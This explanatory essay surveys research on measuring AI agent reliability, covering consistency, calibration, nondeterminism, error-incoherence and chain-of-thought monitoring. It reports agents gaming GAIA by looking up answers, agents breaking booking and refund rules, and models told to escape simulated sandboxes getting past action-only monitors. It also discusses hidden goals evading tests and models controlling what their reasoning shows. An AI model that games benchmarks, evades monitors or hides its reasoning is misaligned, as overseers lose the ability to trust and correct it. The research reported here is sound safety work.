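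The score also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completed only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80, because it failed most of them on every attempt. An agent with that accuracy can't score below 0.44, whereas an agent with 50% accuracy can score 0. Only the four most accurate agents, which completed 75 to 80% of their tasks, scored above 0.80.

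According to Rabanser and colleagues, accuracy rose steadily over two years of model development, but overall reliability, a combined score for consistency, robustness and self-assessment, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a large model can attempt a task in more ways.

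Two corrections make the final figures more accurate than those in the earlier preprint. The old formula for outcome consistency gave 0 to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, so a four-to-one split scored the same as a three-to-two split. The Princeton researchers also discovered that agents could look up GAIA's answers, for example by opening a file that contained them or by visiting websites that had copied the benchmark. An agent that does this can be very consistent without being reliable at the work. The researchers blocked the routes they found and reran the tests.

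### Similar actions in a different order

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes, so Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions. One score uses only how often each type of action occurs. If p and q are the action frequencies in two runs and m is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − (H(p) + H(q))/2.

The divergence between two runs is the number of bits of information that one randomly chosen action gives about which run it came from. It is 0 if the runs have the same frequencies of action types and 1 if they have no action types in common. The consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs.

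The other score takes order into account. It uses the edit distance between two sequences of actions, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. The score is again 1 minus the average distance, with each distance divided by the length of the longer sequence.

Suppose an airline agent verifies a customer's identity, looks up the booking, refunds it and sends a confirmation. On a second run, it looks up the booking, refunds it, verifies the identity and sends the confirmation. The action frequencies are identical, so the first score is 1. Moving the identity check takes one deletion and one insertion, so the second score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. This difference would matter a lot to an auditor because the agent issued the second refund before verifying the customer's identity.

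On the dashboard, scores for types of action range from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for the order of actions range from 0.58 to 0.78. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar kinds of action but vary the order, which they think points to a weakness in planning.

All 15 agents scored lower on the order of their actions than on the mix of actions they used, but the formulas guarantee that no agent can score higher on order. If two runs use an action different numbers of times, the edit distance includes that mismatch as well as any reordering. So only the size of the gap is informative, and nobody has shown how large it would be for an agent that planned well. An auditor's forecast of which tools an agent will use is still likely to be more accurate than a forecast of when it will use them.

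The resources an agent uses also vary between runs of the same task. The dashboard's resource consistency scores, between 0.68 and 0.81, correspond to a standard deviation of very roughly 20 to 40% of the average cost, time or number of calls.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" in a narrower sense than the earlier sections, to mean whether an agent's own confidence, rather than an outside observer's forecast, indicates when it has failed. After each task, the agent reviews its whole conversation history and reports its confidence, from 0 to 100, that its solution is correct.

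To measure calibration, they sort the runs into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|,

where n_b is the number of runs in group b and N is the total. If an agent reports 90% confidence every time and succeeds 60% of the time, its calibration is 0.7. Scores on the dashboard range from 0.36 to 0.93, so the typical gap between confidence and success was 64 percentage points for the worst agent and 7 for the best.

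An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding which runs to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and it is about 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to success. The dashboard's figures range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, which completed 80.0% of tasks, is tied for the lowest.

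Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated, and it has worsened in some recent models. The improvement on τ-bench started from a low level. For most models there, keeping only the highest-confidence runs raised accuracy no more than keeping random runs would have.

Some of the apparent overconfidence came from flaws in the benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues removed 24 τ-bench tasks with errors such as wrong answer keys, calibration improved, because agents were no longer penalized for being confident about correct solutions.

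An outside observer might predict an agent's failures much better or much worse than the agent does. Suppose an agent mishandles every booking that involves an infant but always reports 95% confidence. Its confidence scores don't discriminate between successes and failures, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict each of these failures. Timing also matters, because a confidence score reported after a refund has gone out can prompt an investigation but can't stop the payment.

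### Changed conditions and broken rules

Two other parts of the study are more relevant to the audit questions about new conditions and forbidden actions. To test robustness, the researchers had another model rewrite each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. They then divided accuracy on the rewritten tasks by accuracy on the originals and capped the ratio at 1. The scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. By comparison, most agents performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of their data.

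A ratio of total accuracies before and after rewording can miss changes in the results on individual tasks. An agent that solved one half of the tasks in their original wording and only the other half after the rewrite would score 1, although every result had changed. To measure how predictable an agent is under rewording, an auditor needs to compare the results task by task.

A language model measured compliance by reading each run and looking for broken rules, such as unauthorised changes to a booking or a refund of the wrong amount. Agents kept to the rules in 67 to 99% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave compliance out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but catastrophic harm, the same problem that the exception agent poses for entropy. Their sample is also small for measuring rare violations. If an agent broke no rules in all 130 customer-service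 runs, the rule of three would bound its violation rate at about 2.3%, and even that bound assumes the five runs of each task are independent.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token from a language model's probabilities. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever they could, and the runs still differed. (The reasoning models in the study don't offer the setting and kept their defaults, so part of their variation may be ordinary random sampling.)

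Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to the number of other people using the same server.

1. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 on an ordinary computer, but subtracting first gives 0.1.
2. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. For speed, its software adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.
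3. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one comes out on top, and all later text then follows from a different beginning.

To test this, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the next token, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of this software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

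The original 1,000 answers can look erratic or predictable, depending on the notion of predictability used. Judged by exact repetition, the model is very erratic, since the most common answer appeared 78 times and two runs gave the same text less than 8% of the time. But the answers contained at most log₂ 80, or 6.3 bits, of observed entropy. Spread over 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.007 bits per token, and an observer who knew the common answers could forecast nearly every word.

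The case also resembles the expense agent whose decisions looked random to anyone who couldn't see the claims. Thinking Machines explains that the server does the same thing whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. It seems random to an individual user because the result also depends on other people's requests, which the user can't see.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or version of the processors, like changing the batch size, can change a model's answers. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning and the model's accuracy. An auditor who wants to reproduce a run therefore needs a record of the hardware and software as well as the prompt and the model.

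Removing this variation lets an investigator replay an incident exactly, then change one detail and know that any difference in behaviour comes from that detail. But a thousand identical runs contain no more information than one, and an observer can't learn from them what the agent would do with a different prompt. The keyed agent, for example, is perfectly repeatable, but that doesn't make it easier to forecast.

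### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply a similar idea to errors alone. They ask whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way on every run. Their starting point is a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct behaviour, and variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. They define error-incoherence as the variance's share of the total error:

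error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error, summed over questions.

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its errors cancel out in the average.

The decomposition takes different forms for different tasks. For multiple-choice questions, let y put all the probability on the correct answer, let f be the model's probabilities on one run, and let f̄ be a (geometric) average of those probabilities over runs. The error is the model's average surprise at the correct answer, and it splits into

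KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f).

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

For coding tasks, the researchers record which software tests the model's code passes. If the code passes a particular test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore p. If we treat success at a task as a single test and ignore the effect of small samples, we can compare this measure with Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency.

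| Probability of success | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors an agent makes, and it can rise while the agent becomes easier to predict. An agent that always fails scores as perfectly coherent. If an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 99%, its behaviour becomes much more repeatable, but its error-incoherence increases because the few remaining errors are one-off lapses.

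Random and systematic errors call for different precautions. If an expense agent wrongly approves one claim in ten at random, running it again on a wrongly approved claim will usually produce a rejection, which exposes the error. Rerunning doesn't help when the agent approves every invalid claim from one particular supplier, but once an auditor has found that pattern, the errors are easy to forecast.

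### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now old models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, coding problems, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample to one of the safety questions. They also varied the worked examples in the prompt for the science and general-knowledge questions, so the variance measured there includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling.

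Their most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions. Hard questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning for that question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors were substantially less consistent among the answers with more reasoning.

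Larger reasoning budgets had a much smaller effect in the opposite direction, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced it, because variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is hard to apply to actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment.

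Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent or less so, though this trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

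RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure has little to do with what "incoherent" ordinarily means. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as coherent, and a highly capable model with tiny errors could count as incoherent. RobertM also argues that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments, and that small models in the toy experiment failed because they lacked ability, so their failures don't show how a capable system with the wrong goal would behave.

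Hägele and colleagues replied in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. They accepted that the constant model counts as coherent and that their wording had caused confusion, and one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They maintained that more intelligent systems made less coherent errors in two of their three settings. Those two settings were the toy experiment and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence, so they are weak support for a claim about language models. In their revised summary, they call the relationship between intelligence and coherence inconsistent, which fits the evidence better.

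The finding about longer reasoning has also drawn criticism. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Both points matter for fixing the model, but an auditor who only needs a warning sign can use unusually long reasoning as one, whatever the cause.

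Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this only for the situations they sampled. Someone replying to RobertM says that an agent secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true if the tests include the conditions in which the agent acts on its goal. Otherwise, it makes no such errors during the tests, and its error-incoherence is no evidence of what it will do later.

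### Forecasts from explanations and written reasoning

Agents often explain their decisions, and these explanations might help an observer predict new decisions. To test this fairly, researchers can give two groups of observers the same record of an agent's decisions, give only one group the explanations, and ask both to predict what the agent will do in related cases. The difference in their accuracy measures how much the explanations help. Asking people whether an explanation seems helpful doesn't measure this. In a study by Schuff and colleagues, explanations changed how predictable a program seemed to people without improving their predictions. The program only classified the sentiment of texts, so the result may not carry over to agents that explain a long series of actions.

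A model's direct statements can also be unreliable, as the simulations of Claude Mythos 5's attacks showed. Rabanser and colleagues' study of confidence scores found less striking evidence but covered many more models. Even though the agents could reread everything they had written and done, they were only moderately good at telling their successes from their failures.

Written reasoning can be more useful than an explanation given afterwards, because the model produces it before acting and may need it to reach the decision. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that the text may not reflect the process that produced the conclusion, even when the conclusion is right. They count a correct answer after unsound reasoning as a failure. This rule is sensible for forecasting. If an expense agent reaches the right decision by misreading the policy, an observer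 who uses the correct policy to predict its decisions will be wrong about a later claim where the two readings give different results.

Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In its tests, recent models told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading the reasoning. In November 2026, an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the early stage of training in which a model learns to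 predict text. If that continues, unwritten reasoning will probably increase as the underlying models improve.

Forecasting an agent's decisions takes more computation when its reasoning is unwritten, even if this adds no randomness. Suppose a fixed rule determines an agent's decision from the prime factors of a very long number. The entropy of the decision given the number is then zero, whether or not the agent writes the factors down. If it does, an observer can check them by multiplying them together and then apply the rule. If it writes only the decision, an observer who wants to forecast the next one has to factor the number without help, which could take far longer.

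The example exaggerates the difficulty, because a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token. An observer with a copy of the model can therefore find out what it will do by running it, which takes about as much computation as the agent itself uses. Most outside observers have no copy and must train a monitor to imitate the missing steps, which takes more computing time and more examples. If the agent writes nothing down, they also can't use the length of its reasoning as a simple warning sign.
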